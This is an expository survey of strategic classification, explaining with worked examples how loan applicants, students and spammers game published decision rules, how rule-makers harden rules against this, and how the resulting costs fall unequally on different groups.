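# Strategic Classification and the Gaming of Deployed Decision Rules

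## Why does a decision rule change the people it judges?

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens when people who know something about a decision rule change themselves or their records in response. Banks, universities and employers use such rules to sort applicants, who want a favorable decision. Some applicants open extra credit accounts before asking for a loan. Others retake the entrance test before applying to college, or move to a school where they will rank higher in the class. As a result, the people the rule judges differ from the people whose records its makers used to build it.

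A decision rule, or classifier, is a function that takes a person's features and returns accept or reject. Features are the measured facts about the person that the rule uses, such as income, test scores or the number of credit cards. The label is the fact that the rule is meant to predict, such as whether the applicant will repay the loan, and it is still unknown when the decision is made. To build a rule, a lender gathers training data, which are records of past borrowers' features and labels, and runs an algorithm that looks for the function with the fewest errors on those records.

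The lender then applies that function to new applicants, assuming that they come from the same population as the old ones, with the same link between features and labels. If nine in ten past borrowers with a certain profile repaid, about nine in ten future borrowers with that profile should repay too. A recession can break this assumption, but in strategic classification the rule itself breaks it, because applicants change their features in response to the rule.

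*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name, opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home strongly predicts how well the child will do at school. *Family scholarly culture and educational success* (Evans, Kelley and colleagues, 2010) found across 27 countries that children from homes with many books get three more years of schooling than children from homes with none. An admissions office could therefore do well by including the number of books in its rule, as long as parents don't know about it. Parents who do know can fairly cheaply fill an attic with books nobody will read, which raises the number without making the child a better student.

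### Lying, gaming and improving

These parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic. They could also lie on the form, writing 500 when they have 50, or read with the child every evening, which may well produce a better student. Researchers call buying the unread books gaming, because it changes the prediction but not the label. Reading with the child, if it works, is improvement, because it makes the label itself better.

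Hardt and colleagues point out that gaming in this sense is neither dishonest nor against the rules, which separates it from lying. The rule receives the same input whether a family lies about having 500 books or buys them, and neither helps the child. An inspector who counts the books in the house will catch the lie but find nothing wrong with the purchase.

The standard model covers gaming through real changes to features, but not lying or improvement. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a conference tutorial, lists among the model's assumptions that changes to features are real, which excludes lying, and that they do not affect the label, which excludes improvement. Modellers make both assumptions for convenience, and the second is often wrong. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts a student who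 games an admissions rule by switching schools to raise their class rank with one who studies harder to clear the same bar and becomes a better candidate. A rule-maker who treats both as cheating will try to suppress real improvement.

Even the case of the books is less clear-cut than the example suggests. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Books in the home as important as parents’ education level*, an account of the study by Evans and colleagues, reports that the association holds after accounting for the parents' education, the father's occupation and the country's wealth. If the books themselves partly cause the label, a family that buys them and leaves them lying around the living room may change the label along with the feature. A correlation cannot settle this, however many other factors the researchers allow for, because families that own 500 books may differ from others in unrecorded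 ways. Distinguishing gaming from improvement therefore requires knowing what causes the label.

### The population before the rule and after it

A small example shows how much damage gaming can do. Suppose a lender scores every applicant, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Applicants who score 5 or more are qualified, meaning they will repay, and the rest will not. The lender learns this from past records and accepts everyone who scores 5 or more. The rule makes no mistakes on those records.

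Now the applicants learn the cutoff. Each is willing to raise their score by up to 2 points to be accepted, through changes that don't affect their ability to repay. Someone at 4.2 goes up to 5 and stops, because going higher gains them nothing. Someone at 2 would need 3 points, so they don't try. Someone at 8 has no reason to change anything. Everyone who started between 3 and 5, a fifth of the population, therefore ends up at exactly 5, leaving no one between 3 and 5. The rule now accepts 70% of applicants instead of 50%, and two in seven of those it accepts will default. Its accuracy has dropped from 100% to 80%, although nobody's finances have changed.

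The original distribution is the population's features and labels before anyone responds to the rule. In this example, scores are evenly spread and people who score 5 or above repay. The induced distribution is the population's features and labels after people have responded to the deployed rule. It has a gap below 5, a cluster of people at 5, and an even spread above. Almost everyone who scores 5 in the induced distribution defaults, whereas people with that score repaid in the original distribution.

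Both definitions include the labels because the scores alone don't show whether applicants gamed the rule or improved. Suppose the applicants between 3 and 5 had raised their scores by real improvement, so that whoever reaches 5 will repay. The scores would show the same gap between 3 and 5 and the same heap at 5, but the rule would be right about every applicant. A lender who sees only the scores has to wait for the loans to fall due to find out which happened.

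When a population drifts away from the training data, statisticians usually assume that it stays close to the old one. Rosenfeld explains that the strategic case is different because the choice of rule determines who moves. Only the people in a band just short of the cutoff move, and they all land on the cutoff. With the cutoff at 6, the people between 4 and 6 move instead. Each rule therefore induces its own distribution, so the lender can't sample a single distribution in advance and fit a rule to it.

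Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the law was first mentioned in a paper of his in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. A Lancaster University explainer gives the core of the wording: a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, central banks had targeted the measures of money most steadily linked to incomes, and those links then broke down most badly. The same post describes the law as a throwaway line based on some limited observation, with no deeper analysis. The law does not specify who responds, how far they go or what stops them. The lender's example specifies all three, so the size of the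 collapse can be calculated.

### Applicants are not attackers

Security research had already given computer scientists a theory of how people react to a classifier. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, and fraudsters keep their charges below the amount that triggers an alert. Early work treated the contest as zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

In Rosenfeld's comparison, loan applicants differ from attackers because they want a positive prediction rather than a wrong one. A positive prediction is wrong only for an applicant who will default. An applicant who will repay wants the same prediction as the lender. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models for this reason, since a good college and a good student should both benefit when the college admits the student.

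If an attacker could move every score in the lender's example by up to 2 points in either direction, they would push the people between 3 and 5 up to the cutoff, as before, but also drag the people between 5 and 7 below it. The rule would then be wrong about 40% of the population instead of 20%. A lender who prepares for this attacker is preparing for twice the errors that applicants will cause, because no applicant with a score of 6 wants to be turned down. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the same objection to worst-case planning even where the other side is hostile. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, so a filter that assumes pure malice may be needlessly pessimistic.

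Qualified people respond to rules too. With the cutoff at 6, the rule would reject an applicant at 5.5 even though she will repay. She can avoid this by raising her score half a point. This is gaming by the definition above, because her label doesn't change, but it turns a wrong decision into a right one. However, she has to spend resources to raise her score, which she would not have needed to do under the lower cutoff.

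### From job signals to spam filters to applicants

The idea that people adjust what an institution can observe about them is much older than machine learning. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and must rely on observable traits. Some of these traits are fixed, such as race and sex, and Spence called them indices. A rule that used only indices could not be gamed, but nobody should want a rule that judges applicants by traits like these. Applicants can change other traits, such as education, at some cost. Spence called these signals, and applicants choose them to maximize the offered wage minus the cost of the signal.

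Spence's numerical example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education does nothing for productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units is worth 2, and pays 2 to those who have them and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\* by meeting the requirement and 1 by skipping it, so will skip it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2 by meeting it, so will meet it if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly and makes the employer's belief come true. The requirement can still be needlessly high, since raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive workers more and gives the employer no new information.

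The signal is reliable because education costs some people more than others. Spence observed that if it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Books in the attic are not a reliable signal, because a bookshop charges the parents of weak and strong students the same price.

Spence expected his analysis to carry over to admissions and consumer credit. The employer in his model starts with a belief, hires, sees how the hires turn out, and revises the belief until it is consistent with the results. The employer does not design a rule. The idea that an institution might anticipate people's responses when choosing its rule entered machine learning through work on spam.

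Brückner and Scheffer model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The email provider commits to a filter. The senders, treated as a single player, see the filter and change their messages, so future messages follow a different distribution from past ones. Changing the messages has a drawback for the senders, since spam that has changed too much no longer serves its purpose. Earlier models had both sides move at once, which makes sense only if the senders know nothing about the filter, but they can learn a fair amount by probing it.

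Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves but made the second player a "Contestant," who may or may not deserve acceptance and who faces a "Jury" that wants to judge correctly. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer, they also wanted a rule to do well on the whole population from which the training records come, not only on the records themselves, which requires a proof that success on the sample carries over. Institutions often keep their scoring formulas secret for fear of gaming, and one of Hardt and colleagues' motives was the hope of finding rules that would stay accurate when made public. Their text dates from November 2015, and the literature cites the 2016 published version as the start of the field. Podimata credits them with introducing the problem but prefers the name "incentive-aware" machine learning, though "strategic" is still the usual term.

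Their model is simple because it makes many assumptions. Rosenfeld counts thirteen, among them that everybody knows the rule, that the cost of changing is the same for everyone, that people respond rationally and independently of one another, and that the game runs for a single round. Even if all of these hold, the lender still has to decide which rule to choose, knowing that applicants will respond to it. Whether they hold is an empirical question. Podimata concedes that applicants seldom have full information about the rules they face, so we need evidence of how people respond to real rules for loans, jobs and benefits. A lender who has a good rule and a fair idea of the response would also want to know, before making the first loan, what anyone can guarantee about the rule's accuracy on a population that will not exist until the rule is in force.

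## How should a rule-maker who moves first choose the rule?

A lender who publishes a rule before applicants respond can work out how they would react to each possible rule, then choose the one that will be most accurate once they have reacted. This field calls such a rule hardened or strategy-robust. It may look worse than the alternatives on past records.

Hardt and colleagues modeled this choice as a game with exact payoffs. Each person in a population starts with features *x* and has a true label *h*(*x*), which is +1 if they are qualified and −1 if not. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which maps any set of features to +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant, who represents the whole population, sees *f* and chooses Δ(*x*), the features that a person starting at *x* will present. Moving from *x* to *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*), and both players know this cost function.

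The Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) equals *h*(*x*) for a random member of the original distribution. The Jury applies its rule to the new features, but the decision is correct only if it matches the person's original label, because every change in this model is gaming. The Contestant's payoff is the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)), the decision minus the cost of the change. One person's move does not affect another's decision, so the Contestant's best response is to choose, for each *x*, the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). The highest accuracy any rule can reach against this response is the "strategic maximum", and a Jury that reaches it is playing a Stackelberg equilibrium.

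A person the rule rejects gets −1 if she stays put, or 1 minus the cost of the move if she moves to features the rule accepts. She makes the cheapest move that gets her accepted if it costs less than 2, the difference between −1 and 1, and otherwise stays put. Someone the rule already accepts gains nothing by moving. The 2 only reflects the choice of units. If a loan is worth $600 to an applicant, one unit of cost is $300. However, the model assumes that the loan is worth the same to everyone.

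### Publishing 7 to admit from 5

In the lender's example, applicants will add up to 2 points, which corresponds to a cost of 1 per point. Publishing a threshold of 5 led to an error of 20%. If the lender publishes 7 instead, an applicant at 5.5 adds 1.5 points to reach it. An applicant at 4.5 would need 2.5 points, which is more than she is willing to add, so she doesn't try. The rule approves exactly the people who start above 5 and makes no errors.

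Any threshold *t* from 2 to 10 admits the people who start above *t* − 2, so its error is |*t* − 7|/10. The error is 10% at a threshold of 6, zero at 7, and 10% again at 8, where the rule turns away some people who would have repaid.

The ranking is reversed on the old records. A threshold of 5 makes no errors on them, while a threshold of 7 has an error rate of 20% because it rejects every borrower between 5 and 7, all of whom repaid. A lender who compares rules by their accuracy on past data will therefore pick 5.

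Applicants who start between 5 and 7 are qualified but must now spend to be accepted. The Jury's payoff leaves out this cost, which is known as social burden.

Even the best rule sometimes leaves errors. Suppose a point costs only a third of a unit, so applicants will add up to 6 points. The lender would need a threshold of 11 to avoid all errors, but the scale stops at 10. A threshold of 10 admits everyone who starts above 4 and gives an accuracy of 90%, which is the strategic maximum.

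### Why one number can be enough

Real applicants have many features, and even 20 yes-or-no features give about a million possible profiles. A rule can accept or reject each one. Hardt and colleagues avoid searching through all these rules by making an assumption about how hard it is for applicants to change their features.

Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form *c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)). Here *c*₂(*y*) is the full cost of presenting profile *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the amount subtracted because the person starts at *x*. The two functions are often the same. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more, whichever books it already has. Hardt and colleagues also require every value of *c*₁ to be a value of *c*₂, which ensures that everyone has a zero-cost option.

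For any rule, however complicated, let *s* be the price of the cheapest profile it accepts. A person who starts at *x* can get accepted for *s* − *c*₁(*x*), and will pay this if it is less than 2. The rule therefore admits exactly the people for whom *c*₁(*x*) is above *s* − 2. Since any two rules with the same *s* admit the same people, the lender can replace the complicated rule with "accept any profile whose price is at least *s*" without losing accuracy, and only has to choose *s*.

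The hardened rule thus depends on the features only through the cost of changing them, and the rule-maker uses the labels only to set the threshold. The rule ignores a feature that costs nothing to change, even if it predicts repayment very well. If the cost of reaching people's starting profiles is unrelated to whether they repay, no threshold will do much better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

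Separability is a stronger assumption than it looks. The simplest separable cost is linear, with a fixed cost per unit of each feature and a total that can't fall below zero. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit. An applicant at (3, 4) can then move to (7, 0) at no cost, because lowering the second feature by 4 offsets the cost of raising the first by 4. That might be reasonable if the features are balances in two accounts, but much less so if they are income and years in a job.

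### Finding the threshold from past records

In practice the lender doesn't know everyone's label. Hardt and colleagues therefore define a second version of the game, in which the Jury knows the cost function but has only a sample of labeled records. Their Algorithm 1 chooses the threshold from *m* such records:

1. For each past borrower, find the highest threshold that this borrower would have paid to reach. This is the highest price of any profile between *c*₁(*x*) and *c*₁(*x*) + 2. Add an infinite threshold, which rejects everyone.
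2. For each threshold on this list, work out which of the past borrowers would have got in after responding to it, and count how many of those decisions disagree with the borrowers' labels.
3. Publish the threshold with the fewest disagreements.

The list is long enough because the count can change only when the threshold passes the limit of some borrower in the sample. (The proof assumes that no move costs exactly 2, so ties don't arise.)

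Suppose the lender has five records. Borrowers with scores of 2, 4 and 4.8 defaulted, and borrowers with scores of 5.5 and 8 repaid.

| Candidate threshold | Who gets in after responding | Errors on the five records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | everyone from 2 up | 3 |
| 6 | everyone from 4 up | 2 |
| 6.8 | everyone from 4.8 up | 1 |
| 7.5 | everyone from 5.5 up | 0 |
| 10 | everyone from 8 up | 1 |
| infinite | nobody | 2 |

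The algorithm returns 7.5. In the full population, this rule rejects the qualified people between 5 and 5.5, an error of 5%. The ideal threshold is 7, but five records aren't enough to determine exactly where between 4.8 and 5.5 borrowers begin to repay.

Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough records the result is close to the best possible. Let *ε* be the shortfall from the strategic maximum that the lender will tolerate, and *δ* the chance it will accept of drawing an unlucky sample. The guarantee holds when

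2√(ln(*m* + 1)/*m*) + √(ln(2/*δ*)/(8*m*)) ≤ *ε*/8.

Under this bound, it takes about 400,000 records to keep the shortfall to at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is so high because the bound covers every distribution and every pattern of labels. In the score example, where a single cutoff separates good borrowers from bad, 100 random records would reduce the expected error to about 1%.

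Those records must come from the original distribution. A lender who already publishes a cutoff has records of scores that applicants raised to meet it. Podimata notes that the rule-maker generally can't infer a person's original features from the ones they present.

A stronger version of the theorem lets one set of records serve several purposes. Hardt and colleagues imagine an admissions board that collects data to predict academic success and later wants to use it to find good student-athletes. The stronger guarantee covers every target in a given class at once, but it adds the Rademacher complexity of the class to the left-hand side. This term measures how closely functions in the class can match random labels, so a richer class needs more records.

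### Targets too intricate to learn

The basic guarantee holds for any *h*, the pattern that separates qualified people from the rest, even if *h* is too intricate for any known efficient algorithm to learn from examples. This is possible because Algorithm 1 does not learn *h*.

Suppose applicants repay only if the first decimal of their score is even. A rule that accepts 4.2 and rejects 4.1 tracks this pattern, but an applicant at 4.1 can get accepted by raising their score by 0.1. Applicants can game any rule fine enough to follow the pattern by making similarly small changes. Hardt and colleagues say that the changes made by the Contestant, here the applicant, "smooth out" the difficulty. The lender can therefore ignore this detail without doing worse, because no rule could have used it.

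The theorem guarantees a result close to the strategic maximum, but that maximum may be a low accuracy. With labels that alternate like this, the best possible rule is right about half the time, and so is the one that Algorithm 1 returns.

### When applicants pay for distance

Many plausible cost functions are not separable. An applicant's cost may depend on how far they move, whatever the direction, so lowering one feature can't offset the cost of raising another. Such a cost function is usually a metric, meaning that a move costs the same in either direction and a detour never costs less than the direct route.

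Under a metric cost, profiles no longer have a single ranking by cost. Accepting a profile lets in everyone within a distance of 2 of it. Suppose one profile might let in ten good borrowers and three bad ones. Whether to accept it depends on how many of the ten would get in anyway through another accepted profile. Whether to accept that other profile depends on further profiles, so the lender has to choose the whole set at once.

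Hardt and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. They turn any such list into a population with a metric cost, so that computing the best achievable accuracy closely enough would also reveal whether the list can be satisfied. The problem is just as hard for a lender who knows every applicant's label, so collecting more data would not help.

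The theorem concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out an efficient way to get within, say, 5 points of the best rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that finding a local optimum, which is a rule that no small change would improve, is also intractable in the worst case under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

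Restricting the cost function makes the problem manageable again. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to any cost function that is the minimum of *k* separable ones, as when an applicant can choose the lowest-cost of *k* ways to change. The running time grows as *m* to the power *k*, so the method is practical only for small *k*. Every cost function on a finite population has this form, but *k* may be as large as the square of the population size.

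The lender can also restrict the rule. Many researchers consider only linear rules, which add up the features with fixed weights and accept if the total is high enough. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) works out the best response when moving costs a fixed amount *c* per unit of distance. Everyone the rule would reject who is within 2/*c* of the boundary moves straight onto it, and nobody else moves. If a straight boundary separates qualified people from the rest, the lender can therefore push it back by 2/*c* and make no errors, which is what publishing 7 instead of 5 does for a single score.

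Even linear rules become hard to optimize if applicants differ enough in what they want. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) allows each person to have their own preference between the two decisions. When these preferences are arbitrary and the cost of changing one's features is the squared distance moved, finding the linear rule with the fewest errors on the sample after people respond is NP-hard. The paper also introduces a strategic version of VC dimension, a standard measure of how many records learning takes.

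### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where some of the users' reviews of places are spam. The spam filter has the role of the Jury, and a spammer, like a loan applicant, wants the filter to accept the review. The data has 7,076 examples with 15 features each, and half of the examples are spam.

Most of these features are easy to change, so the cost function represents the revenue a spammer gives up by changing them. Removing links or phone numbers costs 1 per unit, as does gaining followers. Adding words or capital letters costs 0.1. Hardt and colleagues chose these values by hand and describe them as rather arbitrary.

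They compared their rule with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that ignores gaming. To avoid favoring their own method, they gave it the wrong cost function. The true cost, which determined how people responded, mixed the linear cost with squared distance, weighted at 0.1 or 0.3. The algorithm received a purely linear cost with random noise in its coefficients. They also varied how far people were willing to move. Their rule beat the SVM despite both errors in the assumed cost, even when people gamed only a little. A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed cost was even more accurate across a range of settings.

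In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) reran the experiment. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 81% without gaming to about 54% when people responded, barely better than guessing on data that is half spam. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the true cost was almost linear, as the algorithm assumes. Its accuracy quickly fell to 50% as the weight on squared distance increased.

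The two experiments gave different results on how much a wrong cost function matters. Levanon and Rosenfeld divided every feature by the square root of the number of features, so the same budget may have allowed much larger moves relative to the spread of the data. That could explain part of the difference.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also point out that linear costs are fragile because of the free moves described above. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit to change, but the lender slightly misjudges the costs and weights the features 1 and 0.99. An applicant who adds 1,000 to the first feature and subtracts 1,000 from the second gains 10 points at no cost. Unless the weights match the true costs exactly, every applicant can get approved at no cost by moving far enough. In the experiments, the squared-distance term in the true cost prevents this by making long moves costly.

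Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method stayed at about 80% once squared distance had a weight of at least 0.2. However, they trained it on the same cost function that determined the responses in the test, so the result shows what a rule-maker can achieve when it knows the cost, not how well it would cope with unknown responses. Neither experiment observed a spammer reacting to a filter. In both, the researchers computed the responses from the model's assumptions, so the figures don't show whether real people respond this way.

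### An earlier game, tested on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer had already tested their spam game on mail that real senders wrote later. In their version, changing a message lowers the sender's utility by half the squared distance between the old and new features. Small edits therefore reduce utility very little, but doubling the size of an edit quadruples the loss. The senders in their main version care about the filter's numerical score as well as its verdict, so they adjust every message a little, whereas Hardt and colleagues' applicants either go all the way to the threshold or stay put.

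The equilibrium is defined on the training sample. The provider chooses the filter that does best on the training messages after the senders have altered them in response. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this game, because squared distance is not separable.

Brückner and Scheffer had to solve one optimization problem nested inside another to find the filter, because each candidate filter changes the senders' best reply. Such problems are NP-hard in general, even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. But under Brückner and Scheffer's assumptions about the senders, the best reply always shifts a message along the direction of the filter's weights. This leaves one unknown number per message and reduces the two problems to one, for which standard software can find a local optimum.

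They trained each filter on the oldest 400 messages in an email collection and tested it on the rest in date order. Across four collections, their best version was significantly better than an SVM in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. On a collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well, probably because the mail had little time to change. The advantage on the longer collections fits the idea that senders adapt to filters, but mail also changes for other reasons over several years.

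The same version won 16 comparisons and lost 14 against an earlier method in which both sides move at once. So most of the gain in this test came from modeling the senders at all, and very little came from letting the filter move first.

### Training hardened rules by gradient descent

Most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. This method is hard to use for hardened rules because people's responses jump. If the lender raises the threshold slightly, an applicant may still make the effort to reach it, then give up after one more small increase. Most small adjustments don't change who is approved, but a few change it abruptly, so the algorithm has no useful slope to follow.

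Levanon and Rosenfeld avoid this problem by replacing the sharp line between rejection and acceptance with a smooth curve. For each training record, their algorithm computes an approximate best response to the current rule, measures the error on the changed features against the original label, and adjusts the rule. The adjustment accounts for how the response would change with the rule. The method works with any convex cost, such as linear or squared distance. On further data about credit cards and fraud, it came close to the accuracy that a standard classifier achieves when nobody games the rule.

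Podimata objects that this approach has no theoretical guarantees, and that a smooth version of the problem is often unrealistic in the settings that motivated the field, such as lending, where an applicant is either approved or rejected. The smoothing also requires the rule to be linear in the features people can change, which excludes most neural networks.

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, remove that restriction by working from the definition of the best response. Their algorithm searches for the lowest-cost change that the rule accepts, provided that the cost is below 2, instead of weighing acceptance against cost. It also computes how that change would vary with the rule, and uses this to train the rule. On common machine-learning datasets, they report better accuracy after gaming.

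With a neural network, the search can get stuck and miss a change worth making. It can't move someone who wouldn't benefit, because Geary and colleagues check that the rule accepts each change and that the change costs less than 2, and otherwise leave the person where they were. The algorithm may therefore underestimate how many people will game the rule, and a lender who relies on it may set the approval threshold too low.

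## Who pays for a rule hardened against gaming?

In the score example, raising the cutoff from 5 to 7 removes all of the lender's errors, but qualified applicants who score between 5 and 7 must now spend to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to measure this cost.

The social burden of a rule is the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. At a cutoff of 5, the burden is zero. At a cutoff of 7, three-fifths of qualified applicants already score high enough to spend nothing. The other two-fifths need 1 more point on average, and each point costs one unit, so the burden is 0.4 units. If a loan is worth $600 to an applicant, a unit is $300 and the burden is $120 per qualified applicant.

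The definition includes people who would rather give up than try to reach the cutoff. With the cutoff at 8, an applicant at 5.5 would need 2.5 points, which is more than the loan is worth to her, so she doesn't try. Her 2.5 still counts toward the burden. If it didn't, a lender could reduce the burden by setting the cutoff so high that qualified people stopped trying. Milli and colleagues also prefer this definition because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, an assumption they doubt.

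### Accuracy against burden

| Cutoff | Lender's error | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.9 |

Moving from 5 to 6 removes half the errors and adds 0.1 to the burden. Moving from 6 to 7 removes the other half but adds 0.3, because a larger number of qualified people fall short, and by wider margins.

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general under one assumption about costs. Moving to a profile with a better chance of repayment must cost something, and more for a bigger improvement, while moving to a worse profile is free. Every rule then works like a cutoff on the probability of repayment. Any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary, unhardened rule also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg solution, which is the most accurate, therefore has the highest burden of all the cutoffs worth considering.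 (A cutoff of 8 isn't worth considering, since 6 is just as accurate and costs applicants less.)

Milli and colleagues want institutions to consider the cutoffs in between. A university, for example, might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars but barely improves admissions decisions. They also point out that a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side would change its choice given the other's, can be less strict than the Stackelberg solution. If the cutoff is 6, everyone who started between 4 and 6 ends up at exactly 6, and half of them will repay. A lender who sees this cluster gains nothing by rejecting it. Every cutoff from 6 to 7 is an equilibrium, and a cutoff of 6 imposes a quarter of the burden of a cutoff of 7.

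### Groups with lower scores or higher costs

The burden can differ between groups even when their members are equally likely to repay. One reason is that a feature may describe some groups less accurately than others. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application. Careless applicants make them, but so do careful applicants who aren't native speakers, so a qualified non-native speaker looks weaker and must do more to reach the cutoff.

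Milli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers assumed a fixed cost per point and calculated each group's burden at every cutoff. The gap between the groups' burdens widened as the cutoff rose, and it widened faster when the assumed cost per point was higher.

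The theorem guarantees that the gap widens when the scores are skewed and the cost is linear, so the data mainly serve to show that the skew exists. The study did not observe anyone raising a score or measure what borrowers actually spend to raise one.

The other reason is that the same change can be harder for one group to make. Many universities let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that this policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, apparently because men got more research done during the year.

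Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups, A and B, with the same spread of scores and the same link between score and repayment. Each added point costs members of B two units instead of one, so adding more than 1 point isn't worth it to them. At a cutoff of 7, every qualified member of A still gets a loan. Members of B who score between 5 and 6 would have to add more than 1 point to reach the cutoff, so the lender turns away a fifth of B's qualified members.

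B's social burden is 0.8, twice A's. But B's qualified members actually spend only 0.2 on average, half as much as A's, because so many of them give up. Someone who looked only at spending would think B was better off.

### Which errors fall on which group

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied this situation in general in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. In their model, any given improvement in features costs members of the disadvantaged group at least as much as members of the advantaged group. The cost can be higher even when both groups pay the same fee, if the money matters more to the disadvantaged group. The rule-maker knows both groups' costs but must publish one rule for everyone, since institutions can rarely apply different standards by race or sex.

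In the score example, the lender would make no errors with a cutoff of 7 for A and 6 for B. With a single cutoff of 6, it judges B perfectly but accepts members of A who started between 4 and 5 and will default. With a single cutoff of 7, it judges A perfectly but rejects the qualified members of B who started between 5 and 6. With any cutoff in between, it makes some of both errors.

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds however the rule-maker weighs the two kinds of error. The rule-maker's best rule never wrongly rejects anyone in the advantaged group and never wrongly accepts anyone in the disadvantaged group, so all of its mistakes favor the group that can game more easily. The result also holds for many features if costs are linear. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal accuracy applies only when everyone has the same cost function. When the two groups' cost functions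 differ, as they do here, even a lender who knows everything about both groups can't avoid errors.

Which errors the lender prefers depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If A and B are equally large, every cutoff from 6 to 7 gives an overall error of 5%. If A makes up 80% of applicants, a cutoff of 6 gives an error of 8% and a cutoff of 7 gives 2%. A lender who only wants to minimize total errors will then choose 7, and its only errors will be rejections of qualified members of B.

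### How a subsidy can leave both groups worse off

Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can backfire, because the lender may respond by raising the cutoff.

Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 6, which classifies everyone in B correctly, and then offers to pay half of B's costs. Members of B can now add 2 points, just like members of A, so a cutoff of 7 would classify everyone in both groups correctly. If the lender cares enough about errors to pay for the subsidy, it will move the cutoff to 7.

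Only the lender is better off under the new cutoff. A member of B at 5.5 used to pay 1 unit for half a point. She now needs a point and a half and pays 1.5 units for it, even with the subsidy. A member at 6.5 used to get the loan for nothing and now pays 0.5. Nobody in B gains, because the old cutoff already admitted all of B's qualified members. In A, people between 4 and 5 lose the loans they were getting by mistake, and qualified people below 7 pay more.

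Hu and colleagues' example has curved cost functions, scores from 0 to 1, and two equally large groups. Members of A are qualified at 0.4 or above, and members of B at 0.3 or above. Without a subsidy, the lender's best cutoff is 0.398, which wrongly accepts members of A between 0.272 and 0.4. Raising the cutoff to 0.546 would stop this but shut out qualified members of B between 0.3 and 0.43, a slightly wider band. Once the lender pays about 44% of B's costs, the higher cutoff shuts out only those between 0.3 and 0.348, so the lender adopts it. No applicant is better off, and some in both groups are worse off.

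This doesn't happen with every subsidy. If the lender in the score example had used a cutoff of 7 both before and after the subsidy, paying half of B's costs would have let in the qualified people between 5 and 6 and made the change cheaper for the rest. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that a rule-maker who offers a subsidy should keep classifying people the same way. They also show that in some cases the rule-maker and both groups would all prefer a world where nobody could change their features.

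### What fairness constraints achieve

Many methods for fair classification require a rule to accept the same share of each group. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that this doesn't equalize the burden of getting accepted. On the original scores, a cutoff of 7 meets this requirement by accepting 30% of each group. But B's burden is twice A's, and once people respond to the cutoff, the lender accepts 50% of A and only 40% of B.

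Keswani and Celis instead train the rule with a direct limit on the gap between groups in the cost of gaming it. On credit and income data, they report lower costs for the minority group. They see gaming partly as a way for people to correct unfair decisions, as when Black activists reword harmless posts that a moderation system would otherwise flag. On this view, everyone should have an equal chance to game the rule.

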